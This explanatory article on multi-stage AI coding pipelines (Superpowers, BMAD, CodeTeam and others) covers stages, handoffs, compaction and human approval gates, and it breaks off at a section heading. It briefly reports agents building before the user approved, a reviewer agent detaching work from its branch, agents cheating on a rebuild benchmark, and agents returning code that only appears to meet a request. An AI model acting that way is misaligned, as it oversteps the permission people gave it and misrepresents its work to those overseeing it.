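# Multi-stage AI software development pipelines: stages, permissions and human approval

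## What a multi-stage pipeline is and where it came from

In a multi-stage AI software development pipeline, AI agents build software in a series of steps, each of which produces written output for the next. Typical steps are brainstorming, architecture, development, review, testing, security and documentation. The alternative is for a developer to ask one agent for a feature in one long conversation and accept the result. Splitting up the work lets each step have its own instructions, model and limits, and lets a person stop and inspect the work between steps.

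An *agent* is a language model that works towards a goal by calling tools, such as commands that run programs or open files, and using the results to choose its next action. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar definition, in which the model selects the actions. The agent's *context* is everything the model can read at a given moment: instructions, files, messages and earlier tool results. It doesn't include decisions that nobody wrote down. A *harness*, such as Claude Code or Codex, is the software around the model that builds its context, runs its tools and enforces its limits.

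A *stage* is a step of the pipeline with its own task, input, output, context and permissions. An *artefact* is the file or other durable output that a stage leaves behind, and a *handoff* is the passing of work to the next stage or agent. freeCodeCamp's *Agentic AI Engineering in Practice* describes a 2026 framework from Anthropic in which the planning stage saves intent.md, the design stage saves spec.md and the build stage saves plan.md. In this framework, each stage starts by reading what the previous one saved.

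A handoff can have two kinds of barrier. An *automatic check* is a test, scan or model judgement that work must pass before it moves on, with no person involved. An *approval gate* stops work until a person accepts, rejects or changes it. Practitioners often call both "gates", which can mislead, because a pipeline described as having six gates may not involve a person at any of them.

### Password reset in seven stages

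Suppose a small online shop wants to let customers reset forgotten passwords by email. This one-sentence request leaves most of the decisions open.

In brainstorming, an agent asks the shop's owner how long the emailed link should work, whether a reset should log the customer out on other devices, and what the page should display if nobody has registered the address the visitor typed. The owner answers thirty minutes, yes, and the same message as for a registered address. The agent turns the answers into a *specification*, a written statement of what the software must do and how its success will be checked, and the owner approves it.

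A second agent reads the specification and the shop's existing code. It decides that the link will carry a random token, that the database will hold only a scrambled copy of the token, which would be useless to someone who stole the table, and that the shop's existing mail service will send the message. It divides the work into four tasks. A development agent takes them one at a time, writing a failing test and then the code that makes it pass.

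The review agent starts with a clean context, compares the change with the specification, and sends the work back because nothing logs the other devices out. The testing stage then runs the shop's whole test suite and tries the feature as a customer would, including a second click on a used link and a click after thirty-one minutes. The security agent looks for ways someone could abuse the feature, such as requesting a thousand emails to one address, or timing the page's response to learn which addresses have accounts even though the message is the same either way. Finally, a documentation agent updates the help page and the notes for future maintainers, and the owner decides whether the change goes live.

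| Stage | Input | Output | Question it settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brainstorming | The owner's request and answers | Specification | What should a reset do, and for whom? |
| Architecture | Specification, existing code | Design and task list | Where does the token live, and which parts change? |
| Development | One task, the relevant files | Code and its tests | Does this piece work? |
| Review | Code change, specification | Findings, or acceptance | Is this what the owner asked for, and is it sound? |
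| Testing | The assembled feature | Test report | Does it work as a whole, and does the rest of the shop still work? |
| Security | Code, design, running feature | List of weaknesses | How could someone abuse it? |
| Documentation | Specification, final code | Help page, maintenance notes | What must users and later developers know? |

Real pipelines are less orderly than the table. Review sends work back, and a security finding can reopen the architecture. The early stages also matter more than the table suggests. If the owner had agreed to a link that never expires, the tests would have confirmed that it never expires, and only a reviewer willing to question the specification would have caught the mistake.

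### From inspection meetings to role-playing agents

Staged development is much older than language models. In 1970 Winston Royce described large software projects as a sequence running from requirements through design and coding to testing, and warned that it was risky to go straight through without returning to earlier stages. In 1976 Michael Fagan of IBM added formal checks, now called Fagan inspections. A small group with assigned roles (a moderator, the designer, the programmer and a tester) examined a design or piece of code in detail to find errors, and the work had to meet written exit criteria before the project moved on. Errors cost far less to fix at that point than after release.

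Today's pipelines keep the exit criteria and the outside reader. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (Shafique, Miller and Heymann, 2026) cites Fagan for the separation of design, implementation and review, and its five-stage pipeline gives those jobs to different agents. In the design stage, one agent writes the architecture and the plan, a separate critic agent looks for gaps and contradictions until it finds no more, and the human operator decides anything the specification leaves out or leaves ambiguous.

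Language models first took on the roles in two research systems of 2023, ChatDev and MetaGPT. ChatDev simulated a small software company, in which agents playing a chief executive, a chief technology officer, a programmer, a reviewer and a tester talked in pairs through phases of design, coding, testing and documentation. MetaGPT's agents played a product manager, an architect, a project manager, an engineer and a quality tester. They exchanged structured documents, such as a requirements document and an interface design, while ChatDev's agents relied mostly on dialogue. Later pipelines kept the practice of exchanging documents. Both systems ran on models far weaker than current ones, so their scores are only of historical interest. The roles were meant to improve the software the models produced, and in both systems the basic run went from a one-line request to a finished program without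 human approval.

### Superpowers

Superpowers is a package of *skills*, which are written instructions that an agent loads for a certain kind of work. Jesse Vincent and colleagues at Prime Radiant made it, and developers add it to an existing harness. Simon Willison's *Superpowers* described its first release as a Claude Code plugin in October 2025. By late November 2026, Anthropic's *Superpowers* page in the plugin directory showed 1,009,371 installs.

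The workflow in the Superpowers documentation starts with brainstorming, which produces a saved design. Once the user approves the design, the agent makes a separate working copy of the code and writes a plan that divides the job into small tasks. A controlling agent then starts a new agent, called a *subagent*, with its own context for each task. The subagent writes tests before code, a reviewer inspects the result, and at the end the user chooses whether to merge the work. UT Austin's *Superpowers*, a set of teaching slides on version 6.3, lists a condition for every handoff. A design is ready to hand off when a human approves it, and a plan is ready when an agent that never saw the earlier conversation could carry it out.

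Since version 6.0 in June 2026, Superpowers has used a single reviewer for each task, which reads the change once and gives two verdicts, one on whether the subagent built exactly what the plan asked for and one on the quality of the code. One broad review of all the work then closes the run, according to the project's release notes in Releasebot's *Jesse Vincent Release Notes* (2026). Many descriptions still mention the earlier process, in which a separate reviewer gave each verdict. The two reviews were merged to reduce cost, and Massively Parallel Procrastination's *Superpowers 6* (2026), a post on Vincent's blog, puts the saving at about 15% in time and tokens (the units of text that model providers bill for) on the project's own test suite. In March, the project had already replaced its separate reviewers of specifications and plans with a checklist that the writing agent works through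 itself, with the same defect rate, according to Massively Parallel Procrastination's *Superpowers v5.0.6* (2026). In October, the project reintroduced a separate reader for designs, a subagent that reads the design as if it had to build it and lists the questions it would still need to ask.

Human approval has moved towards the start of the pipeline. In one session, an agent took the remark "that scope is ok" as permission to begin building. Since September, the user reviews the saved plan before anything runs, and approving an idea no longer counts as approving a plan the user has not seen. In test conversations for version 7.0.2, the newest that Releasebot listed in early November, the agent never built before approval, whereas the previous version had done so four times. Builds are also interrupted less often. The controlling agent now resolves most conflicts in a plan itself and records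 its decisions. This change followed a session in which work was blocked for almost nine hours by a question the agent could have decided. Only destructive or irreversible actions still wait for a person. In a cheaper "Native" mode, one session builds everything instead of using a subagent for each task, and a fresh reviewer reads the whole result once.

### The BMAD Method

The BMAD Method divides the work by profession. BMad Method's *Named Agents* describes six agents: a business analyst, a technical writer, a product manager, a user-experience designer, a system architect and a senior engineer, each with a first name and a speaking style. They belong to four phases (analysis, planning, "solutioning" and implementation), and each phase's documents become context for the next. In the older description on Mintlify, a requirements document informs the architecture, which informs the "stories",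 small units of work that the developer agent builds one by one. BMad Method's *Workflow Map* names what each workflow produces: a story file, then working code with tests, then a verdict of "approved" or "changes requested".

None of the six agents is a tester. According to BMad Method's *Agents*, the developer agent's menu includes test generation and code review, and a fuller "Test Architect" comes as a separate module. A named agent is a persona with a list of skills, so the architect and the developer can be the same model under different instructions, and the persona alone does not restrict which tools either can use. Keeping their contexts separate requires starting a new session, which BMad Method's *Build a Change* recommends for every build because reusing a session can mix contexts.

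BMAD too has become lighter for small jobs. From version 6.12 (September 2026), the build workflow investigates a change before deciding how much process it needs, and simple changes get a two-section specification and finish in one session, according to NewReleases' *BMAD-METHOD v6.12.0*. BMad Method's documentation says that human control in this workflow has moved to a few points, when people clarify the intent, approve the specification and review the final product. Superpowers started from a different design but now involves people at nearly the same points. BMAD also offers an unattended variant, described in BMad Method's *Autonomous Development Loops*, that clarifies, specifies, implements and reviews a change, then records how the run ended.

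### Which stages researchers have studied

Research covers the stages unevenly. *Assistance to Autonomy* (Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) sorted 92 peer-reviewed studies of agents in software development by the phase of work they addressed. Maintenance had the most studies, with 20, followed by testing with 18, deployment and operations with 14, coding with 12 and requirements with 7. Design and architecture, counted together, had 3, the same as project management. The other 15 studies covered several phases at once. Only 13 of the 92 took place in an industrial setting, and 5 of those addressed testing, more than any other phase.

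The three researchers attribute the pattern to how easily someone can verify the output. An agent can use a passing or failing test to correct itself without a person watching, but no comparable signal exists when someone specifies the wrong thing. So there is least evidence for the early stages, where a pipeline like the one for password reset has its first approval gate. The count has no separate rows for security or documentation.

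These counts of papers are weak evidence of actual use. No industrial study fell under coding, for example, although companies use coding agents widely. The counts also exclude blogs, reports and other unreviewed material, where most accounts of systems like Superpowers and BMAD appear.

### Two reasons for splitting the work

One reason to divide the work is to improve its quality or speed. Shafique and colleagues give three arguments for handing small tasks to fresh subagents: a model does better on a small, clearly specified problem, a clean context prevents early mistakes from accumulating, and independent tasks can run in parallel.

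The other reason is control. Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues describe a system for deciding whether automotive software is ready for release. One agent reasons freely about the release strategy, while the agent that carries it out can choose only from a fixed list of actions. They consider that list key to the system's adoption in industry because it limits what can go wrong. The list would have this benefit even if dividing the work between two agents didn't improve the decisions.

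Evidence that a pipeline produces good code does not show that it keeps agents from doing damage, or vice versa. Shafique and colleagues used their pipeline to write ten standard Linux programs from the manuals, then tested them with random input, a method known as fuzz testing. The programs were typically as reliable as the human-written versions, and often more so. This is good evidence about the output of a staged process under a careful operator. But the study compared the programs with human code, so it does not show how much the stages contributed, whether a single agent would have done as well, or whether the operator could have stopped an agent from doing damage. The Superpowers project, by contrast, made its reviewers read-only after one that switched between versions of the code had been detaching later work from its branch. This change protects the code from the reviewer, which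 is useful even if the reviewer catches no more bugs than before.

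## Brainstorming and architecture: deciding what to build before code exists

Brainstorming and architecture produce the documents that every later stage treats as instructions.

### From a request to a list of tasks

*A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (Abdo and Brom, 2026) describes a workflow for Claude Code that divides the early work into four documents: a decision record, a specification, a plan and a task list. The user approves each document in words before the agent starts the next.

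To write the decision record, the agent interviews the user, asking one question per message. When the answer is open, it can propose alternatives, such as an emailed link or a six-digit code for the shop's password reset. The record holds the choice, the rejected alternatives, the consequences, and an observable event that should reopen the decision, such as one customer in fifty complaining that the email never arrived. If the user chooses the link, a later agent that reads the record has no reason to propose the six-digit code again.

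Before writing the specification, the agent does research and fills in a feasibility table. It must confirm every technical claim in the table against a source it has opened. For example, it might need to confirm that the shop's mail service delivers within a few minutes, because a link that expires after thirty minutes is useless if the email takes an hour.

The plan turns the specification into a design. The agent reads the existing material, lists the files it expects to change and the likely side effects, and states how to verify each step. The design also has to define *interfaces*, the agreed points where one piece of code calls another. In the password example, one function might take an email address and always return the same reply. Another might take a token and a new password and return "changed", "expired" or "already used". Once the interfaces are settled, one agent can build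 the web page while another builds the database code.

Finally, the agent splits the plan into small tasks for a developer agent that has seen nothing else, and lists the files each task may change. Every requirement needs a task. In the password example, none of the four tasks covered logging out other devices, so the reviewer had to send the work back.

Abdo and Brom analysed nine features they had built with a workflow in which a read-only reviewer agent checks each document against a fixed list of defects. In the four projects with surviving reports, the first review found a blocking defect in 15 of 20 documents, although the reviewer's instructions were to expect no defects most of the time. First drafts of plans may well be that unreliable. But the study had no control condition, so it doesn't show how much the reviews improved the finished work.

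### Weak and strong acceptance criteria

An *acceptance criterion* is a condition that the finished software must meet. These two cover the same requirement:

| | Criterion |
|---|---|
| Weak | Reset links should expire after a reasonable time. |
| Strong | A reset link must work once, within 30 minutes of the request. If a customer opens it later or a second time, the page must offer a new link and leave the password unchanged. |

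Under the weak criterion, a developer agent could choose a 24-hour limit, write a test for it and pass. The strong criterion lets a tester who never spoke to the owner try the link at 29 minutes, at 31 minutes and twice in a row, and get a clear result each time.

Claudino, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development*, give the example of a request to make a database query "fast". A colleague would probably ask how fast and under what load, but an agent may choose its own answer and return code that appears to satisfy the request. One practitioner said their team writes "must" instead of "should" because an agent may treat "should" as optional.

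Claudino and colleagues scored the specifications, plans and tasks of 114 open-source projects on ten qualities, including whether each requirement has only one meaning and whether someone can verify it. In the top third of projects, bug fixes made up 11.8% of commits (saved changes to the code), compared with 20.4% in the bottom third. Better specifications may have prevented some bugs, but the top third also had a median of 12.5 contributors against 3 in the bottom third, and larger teams differ in many other ways. Results for bug density were mixed, and they treat the association as a hypothesis to test.

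### What clarifying questions add

The evidence for asking questions is stronger, because researchers have run the same tasks with and without them. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 tasks built from real jobs on the freelance platform Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. The coding agent received an incomplete request and could question a simulated client, a second model that knew the full requirements. The agent then had to build the software without further help, and it passed a task only if the software passed every acceptance test.

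Li and colleagues compared three conditions on two of the cheaper models:

| Model | No questions | Questions before coding | Full requirements from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking questions closed about half to three-fifths of the gap between an incomplete request and a complete one. Part of the gain came from the setup, because the missing information included how the tests would run the program and what output they expected. The simulated client was also always available and had clear requirements, and a supervising model checked its replies before the agent saw them. Asking a busy or undecided person could help less.

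The timing of the questions mattered too. When the agents could alternate between asking and coding, the pass rates fell to 26% and 13%. Li and colleagues suggest that the agents confused old assumptions with newer answers. The drop supports a separate brainstorming stage, at least for these two models.

Agents also stopped asking questions too soon. By the end of the questioning, the client had fully disclosed an average of 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements, depending on which of the nine models was asking. These averages exclude unusually short and long conversations. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, passed only 67% of the tasks.

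*Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of software tasks with missing information, found that performance often levelled off or fell as agents asked more questions, while the burden on the user grew. *CONTRA* (2026) chooses which questions to ask by generating programs under the alternative answers to each question and checking whether they behave differently. If the shop's reset works the same way whichever answer the owner gives, the agent has no reason to ask. With the same underlying model, CONTRA found more of the necessary questions than Claude Code did.

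### How much a plan should fix

If a plan has too little detail, the developer agent has to guess, but too much detail can pass a mistake to every later stage. For example, if the architect agent wrongly decides that each customer has only one email address, every developer agent builds on that assumption. The maximum level of detail is harder to set than the minimum, which Eisele (2026), in *Code Review After Code Gets Cheap*, puts at enough specification to check correctness.

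*Spec-driven development* means writing a specification first and having agents build from it. For *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 practitioners and examined 266 public software repositories. Most of the toolmakers they interviewed wanted specifications to describe what to build but not how, yet an estimated 77.6% of the specifications in the repositories contained implementation detail. Users added it where they didn't trust the agent, or where the agent needed knowledge it couldn't infer, such as how the company's internal systems work.

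Three-quarters of the specifications with such detail named particular functions, files, data structures or library versions. These can change while the software's behaviour stays the same, so the specification soon goes out of date. If the shop extends its links to an hour and nobody updates the specification, an agent that later reads it may change them back to thirty minutes. Such updates seem uncommon. In the projects that *Is This Code Mine?* (2026) examined, students edited only 12% of specifications after implementation had started.

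A sensible middle course is to settle in advance the behaviour the user cares about, the interfaces that several tasks share and any decision that would be hard to reverse, and to let the developer agent decide the rest. Agarwal and colleagues also advise people to write or approve the acceptance criteria even when agents produce everything else. If one agent writes the specification, the code and the tests, a single misunderstanding can affect all three.

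It is less clear that a written specification improves the code. Most of the practitioners said agents became more reliable, but they couldn't separate this from improvements in the models. One team on Reddit reported that its spec-driven runs used two to three times as many tokens and took about twice as long as direct prompting. The team said it "couldn't prove it improved the code". Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the benefit may come from people working out what they want. To test this, they propose comparing agents that receive a specification, agents whose users write one but withhold it, and agents whose users write none.

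### SDAD and the waterfall objection

*SDAD* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) proposes a strict, four-phase form of this practice called Spec-Driven Agentic Development. An agent first questions people about their requirements, constraints and business rules. The answers become a formal specification of interfaces, logic, data and acceptance criteria. Agents then write the code and supporting tests, and separate agents verify the result against the specification. A person signs off the requirements before they bind later work, and a person also gives approval before merge or release.

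Nguyen and Nguyen judge a specification by whether it covers edge cases and failures, avoids contradictions, allows only one interpretation of each requirement, and makes every requirement testable. They argue that vagueness does more harm as agents do more of the work, because an agent can spread one misunderstanding across many files in a single run. They model this as H(C) ≈ αe^(−βC), where C is the clarity of the specification from 0 to 1, H is the probability that the agent invents something false, and α and β are positive constants. The probability rises ever more steeply as clarity falls. The equation is best read as a hypothesis, since they list measuring specification quality as an open problem.

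Critics can object that this repeats waterfall development, the one-way sequence Royce warned against, in which teams sometimes discovered months later that the customer needed something else. People often learn what they want by using a first version, and a signed document makes it harder to act on what they learn.

Nguyen and Nguyen reply that the delay caused most of the problems. If agents can build from a specification in hours, the specification has less time to become outdated, and a team can approve smaller batches for shorter periods. Their model also feeds verification results back into the requirements. According to *Spec-Driven Development* (2026), when verification shows that the code doesn't match the specification, the team either corrects the code or revises the specification.

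The reply is convincing for work that agents can easily rebuild. It is weaker for a database of customer records or an interface that other companies already use, because new code doesn't undo those commitments. Each revision also needs another approval, and most of the tool users Agarwal and colleagues interviewed read specifications only in part or had other agents review them. Several of the practitioners said their intentions kept developing as they built, and some made a prototype first when they had only a vague idea.

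Nguyen and Nguyen also argue that changes in the middle of a run lower the quality of an agent's work. The timing result from Li and colleagues is consistent with this. Their experiment supports asking early, but the simulated client's requirements never changed, so it can't show what happens when a real customer sees the first version and wants something different.

### CodeTeam: which parts of a design stage help

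*CodeTeam* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the parts of a design process separately. The system builds a whole Python repository from a requirements document. Four architect agents each draft a design. They have different preferences, such as a minimal or a layered structure, and see only short summaries of one another's ideas, which helps keep the designs distinct. They can also use *retrieval*, a search that adds relevant material to a model's context. Here it supplies summaries and file layouts of five examples from a collection of 1,240 public repositories.

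Each design lists the files, their purpose, the functions they offer to other files, their dependencies and the developer agent that owns each one. Software discards designs with errors such as missing owners or circular dependencies. A "CTO" agent scores the rest from 0 to 8 and turns the winning design into a contract. Developer agents can't create files that aren't in the contract.

In CodeTeam, a developer agent sees its own file, the relevant part of the design and *interface briefs*, which are short descriptions of the functions it needs from other files. It works on its own *branch*, a separate line of changes in the project's version history. When it changes an interface, CodeTeam updates the briefs for the agents that use that interface. A quality agent writes temporary tests from the requirements and the design, then runs them. It sends failures back to the developer agent responsible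 for the file, for at most three rounds of repair.

Wang and colleagues ran every system on Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open-weight model. Across 104 projects, CodeTeam's code passed 48.24% of the original projects' tests, compared with 43.25% for CodeS, an earlier system that also sketches a design before coding. A simpler system with a coordinator and workers reached 46.57%, and its difference from CodeTeam was not statistically significant. In 520 attempts, none of the systems produced a repository that passed all the tests. CodeTeam used about four times as much computing time as CodeS. When given a similar amount of computing time to CodeTeam, CodeS reached 46.06% and a single agent reached 45.80%.

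The researchers then ran thirteen *ablations*, experiments that remove or change part of a system and measure the effect. They started from a version with retrieval, which had a structural score of 55.90 on 19 projects. This score measures how closely the layout and outline of the code match a human-written project. For eight of the ablations, they also measured the share of tests passed on 24 projects. The starting version passed 55.00%.

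| Change to CodeTeam | Structural score (points) | Tests passed (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| One architect, with the savings spent on coding | −1.58 | −1.24 |
| Four designs from the same prompt | −0.68 | Not measured |
| First valid design wins, without ranking | −1.18 | −0.64 |
| Direct implementation plan, without the design contract | −3.88* | −5.31 |
| No retrieval | −1.88* | Not measured |
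| Always four developer agents | −0.08 | −0.05 |
| Files assigned to developers in rotation | −0.58 | Not measured |
| No rewriting of dependent files after an interface change | −1.28 | Not measured |
| Full source files instead of interface briefs | −0.28 | Not measured |
| Files built in alphabetical order, not by dependency | −1.48 | −2.52 |
| One shared working copy, without branches | +0.22 | +0.26 |
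| Interface briefs never updated | −2.08* | −3.37 |
| No testing and repair | −4.58* | −7.17* |

*Statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.*

Test-driven repair made the largest difference and was the only part with a statistically significant effect on the tests passed. The design contract made the second-largest difference, but its effect on the tests narrowly missed significance (p = 0.055). Removing the contract also changed other parts of the workflow, so the result doesn't isolate the value of the document itself.

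The evidence for competing architects is weaker. All three changes to the competition lowered the scores, but none of the differences was significant. In a separate comparison with five retrieved examples, the structural score was 53.4 with two architects, 55.9 with four and 56.9 with six. More designs may therefore help a little, but they take more computing time.

Retrieval made layouts more like those of human projects, but Wang and colleagues didn't measure whether removing it affected the tests. The benefit depended on the number of examples. With four architects, three examples gave a structural score of 54.1, almost the same as the 54.0 without retrieval.

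Keeping interface briefs current mattered more than adding detail. Scores fell when the briefs weren't updated after planning, while full source files scored no better than short descriptions. Separate branches had no measurable effect on quality. They can still give more control by making it easier to discard an unwanted change, but neither score would measure that benefit.

### Test sets before code

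CodeTeam's quality agent writes its tests partly from the same design that the developers follow, so it may miss what the design omits. The repositories it accepted passed an average of 55.2% of the original projects' tests, compared with 40.0% for those it rejected. Its judgement was useful, but acceptance fell far short of proving that the software worked.

The workflow in Hung and Yeung's *Re-opening open-source science through AI assisted development* (2025) gives a person more control over the tests. A scientist acts as lead architect and works with a planning agent, which runs on a slower and more expensive reasoning model. Together they divide the goal into modules and define "Gold Test Sets" before coding begins. A cheaper coding agent then builds each module separately and runs its tests, and the scientist and the planning agent evaluate the results. Modules that pass go into the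 main program after a review, and the coding agents check that the existing functions still work. The scientist reviews the whole program at the end and can try it on real data.

Hung and Yeung used this workflow to extend STAR, a program that matches RNA sequencing data to a genome. Only the vendor's software could process data from Flex, a newer laboratory method. One scientist with AI assistance added the new functions in six weeks, and the program grew by 16,064 lines of C++ to 43,849. This is a single case with no comparison, so it can't show how much time the test sets saved or how many errors they prevented.

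The two researchers warn that the method requires deep knowledge of the field and isn't suitable for software novices. A person can define a reliable test set only if they know what a correct result looks like. The shop's owner can decide that a link should last thirty minutes, but would probably need a security specialist to define a test for whether the page's response time reveals who has an account.

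## What each stage knows: separate contexts, handoffs and documentation

In the password-reset pipeline, the development agent receives the specification, one task and a few files, but not the owner's conversation with the brainstorming agent or the designs the architect rejected. This separation can prevent some errors, but it also leaves the agent without any information the architect failed to write down, and with little reason to doubt what it reads.

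### Why a stage may start with a fresh context

One reason is that contexts get long. By the time an agent has built a feature, its context may hold dozens of files, failed commands and abandoned ideas as well as the owner's instructions. Models tend to give less weight to material in the middle of a long context, so an early instruction can have less effect even though it is still there.

The other reason is that a reviewer who has read the author's reasoning may accept the author's assumptions. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested this by having Claude Opus 4.6 review 30 items under four conditions. The items were code, technical documents and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. The F1 score combines the share of planted errors the reviewer found with the share of its findings that were correct.

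| Reviewer | What it could see | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | The finished work only | 28.6% |
| Same session, one review | The full history | 27.1% |
| Fresh session with the original request | The request and the finished work | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | The full history and the first review | 21.7% |

Only the difference between the top and bottom rows held up across repeated runs, and those two conditions also differed in the language of the review. Song's first version reported a clear advantage for the fresh session over all three alternatives, but Song narrowed the claim after excluding one run whose records couldn't be verified. The experiment therefore supports using a fresh session for a second review, but it doesn't show that this works better than a single review in the original session. Even the fresh reviewer found only about 27% of the planted errors.

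### Three ways to continue a long job

An agent that has worked for hours can keep its growing context, replace the context with a summary, or stop and let a fresh agent continue from an artefact.

| Method | What it preserves | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| One growing context | Every message and result in its original wording | Some of the influence of early instructions |
| Summary in place | Usually the goal and recent progress | Whatever the summary omits, often rules about how to work |
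| Fresh agent with an artefact | What the previous agent wrote down | Everything else, including failed attempts and unstated decisions |

A growing context can also contain outdated facts. In an example from *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (2026), an agent read a shop's settings file, which gave free shipping to orders of 100 or more. The threshold then dropped to 50 without the agent seeing the change. When the user asked whether an order of 60 qualified, the agent answered no, because the old file contents were still in its context.

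The second method is called *compaction*, and harnesses usually trigger it when the context is 90–95% full. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) describes a summary as a prediction of what the session will need next. The summary also rewords the session, which can make a tentative idea look settled. If the shop's owner said "thirty minutes is probably fine, but let me ask support", a summary might read "links expire after thirty minutes".

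*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measured what is lost when an agent's context is summarised, or compacted. For the two models with the largest usable contexts, compacting earlier and more often made no measurable difference to task scores. However, summaries did lose rules in one benchmark, where agents had to rebuild a program under three restrictions: no copying it, no using the internet and no wrapping the original. Although the summarising prompt explicitly asked for constraints, an average of 0.92 of these rules were missing from the first summary, 1.93 from the tenth and 2.65 from the thirtieth. Each summary drew on the previous one, so a lost rule did not come back.

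Salle and colleagues found a similar pattern in 44 real coding sessions. Summaries dropped 6.2% of the users' feature requirements, but 35.9% of instructions about how to work and 36.8% of instructions about what to leave alone. An agent can often recover a requirement by rereading its own files, whereas an instruction like "don't touch the checkout code" may exist only in the conversation. The loss varied by model, and newer models may lose less. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped about half a rule per summary, while GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73. The lost rules did not explain why agents cheated, because the cheating began before the first summary.

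Harnesses have several ways to limit the damage. *CliffCompaction* (2026) avoids summaries of summaries by shortening tool calls and their output according to fixed rules. Gemini CLI was the only agent in the survey *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) that checked its own summaries. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a permanent log of events outside the context, which the agent can search later. But a saved record only helps if the agent knows to look in it. When Salle and colleagues saved the full history to a file and told the agent where it was, task scores didn't improve.

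Starting a fresh agent from an artefact also loses information, but at a planned point. The previous agent writes the artefact in a known format when its work is finished, and a person or an automatic check can inspect it before anyone relies on it. Nobody normally reads a compaction summary before the agent continues. The value of restarting also depends on the model. Anthropic found that resets it had added for Claude Sonnet 4.5 were unnecessary for Claude Opus 4.5.

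### One handoff, field by field

Here is what the architect might hand to the development agent in the password example:

| Field | Entry | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A customer can set a new password through an emailed link, which also logs out their other devices. | Specification, approved by the owner |
| Decision | Store only a scrambled copy of the link's token. Rejected: storing the token itself, which a thief could use. | Decision record |
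| Constraint | Do not change the checkout code. | Owner's message |
| Evidence | The mail service delivered twenty test messages within two minutes. | Test log, with date |
| Evidence | Changing a password already logs out all devices. | None |
| Open question | Should the limit on reset emails apply to each address or each visitor? | Owner to answer |

The goal lets the development agent notice when a task, carried out exactly as written, would still leave the customer without a working reset. The rejected alternative is included, as in any decision record, so that agents don't reopen the choice. Constraints need their own field because summaries often drop them. Evidence can go out of date while a decision stays in force, so the two need separate fields. The open question is listed so that the agent asks about it rather than picking an answer.

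The second item of evidence is false. Suppose the architect saw a function named `end_sessions` in the login code and assumed that a password change calls it. The development agent treats this as a finding, so it writes no code to log anyone out. If the documentation agent copies the line into the maintenance notes and the help page, an agent working on the shop next year will find three documents that agree only because they repeat the same guess.

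The reviewer worked from the specification and still caught the omission. If it had also read the architect's note, it might have taken the note as an explanation for the missing code.

Recording sources makes such a line easier to question. That line has no source, so the development agent should treat it as an assumption. Even a cited source wouldn't prove it, because the architect could have misread the login file. Logging in on two devices, changing the password and checking the second device would show whether the line is correct.

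### ExecuGraph: typed fields and their limits

*Typed fields* are another safeguard. A program defines which fields a handoff has and what kind of value each one can hold, such as text, a whole number or true/false. Deekshith, Prabha and colleagues (2026), in *ExecuGraph*, built a six-agent coding system around one shared record of this kind. These are its main fields:

| Field | Contents | Written by | Used by |
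|---|---|---|---|
| `problem` | Text of the task | User | Planner, generator, evaluator, explainer |
| `plan` | Text: algorithm, steps, expected running time | Planner | Generator, explainer |
| `code` | Text of the program | Generator, later the optimiser | Reviewer, evaluator, optimiser, explainer |
| `review` | Structured list of possible failures and their severity | Reviewer | Kept as advice |
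| `evaluation` | True/false for passed, test results, type of error | Evaluator | Software that chooses the next step |
| `retries` | Whole number | Workflow software | Software that chooses the next step |

Each agent can write only to its own fields, so the reviewer can't mark a test as passed. The software accepts code only if `evaluation.passed` is true, and that value is set by running the program. If the tests fail and retries remain, the generator tries again with the error output. The reviewer can't block code, because in early versions it confidently rejected correct programs. The optimiser may replace passing code only if its own version also passes.

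These rules control the form of a claim and who can make it, but not whether the text in `plan` is right. The planner runs at most once per task, so a bad plan stays in the record through every retry. On 30 programming problems, the full system solved 76.7%, and a version without the planner solved 80.0%. Deekshith and colleagues suggest that the planner sometimes chose a plausible but wrong algorithm and misled the generator. This is a hypothesis, because the version without the planner had only two trials per problem.

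The whole system had no clear advantage either. It scored 3.3 percentage points above a single attempt by one agent and 6.7 points below one agent that could retry after failed tests, but neither difference was statistically significant. It also used about seven times as many tokens as the retrying agent. These results used a 7-billion-parameter model. With a larger model, the full system's score on graph problems rose from 57.5% to 80.0%, but its scores on the other two problem types fell and the overall result hardly changed.

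### ReCodeAgent: removing one stage at a time

*ReCodeAgent* (Ibrahimzada, Kroening and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence for separate stages. The system translates whole projects from one programming language to another. An analyser agent writes three documents: a study of the original project, a list of replacement libraries and a design for the new project. A planning agent turns these into a list of every function and class to translate, a table matching old names to new ones, empty files with the right structure, and an ordered plan. A translator fills in the files, and a validator runs tests and reports failures to the translator.

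The planner writes scripts to check whether every item on its list exists in the original code and whether it has missed any files, rather than relying on its own reading of the project. These scripts can catch an invented function before it reaches the translator.

Running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the full system passed 86.5% of 2,107 tests across 118 projects. The agents hadn't seen those tests. Ibrahimzada and colleagues then tried five reduced versions:

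| Version | Change in tests passed (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| No analyser | −22.7 |
| No planner | −25.3 |
| No validator | −30.3 |
| One agent with a short prompt for the whole task | −61.2 |
| One agent with all the stages' prompts joined together | −62.4 |

Without the analyser, later agents explored the code repeatedly and filled their contexts. Without the planner, the translator had no order to follow and often repeated its attempts. Without the validator, the translator had to translate and validate in the same context, so it took more steps, looped more, accumulated mistakes and often ran into memory problems.

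This last result doesn't isolate the effect of sharing a context, because removing the validator also removed the independent test reports. The single agents performed worst even though one of them had every stage's instructions, so the instructions alone didn't produce the gain. Some of the gain may have come from extra time, because each agent could run for 5,000 seconds and the full system could repeat translation and validation up to five times. Ibrahimzada and colleagues ran each experiment once. Translation is unusually well suited to handoffs, because the original program defines what the new one must do.

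### Cognition's argument against splitting the work

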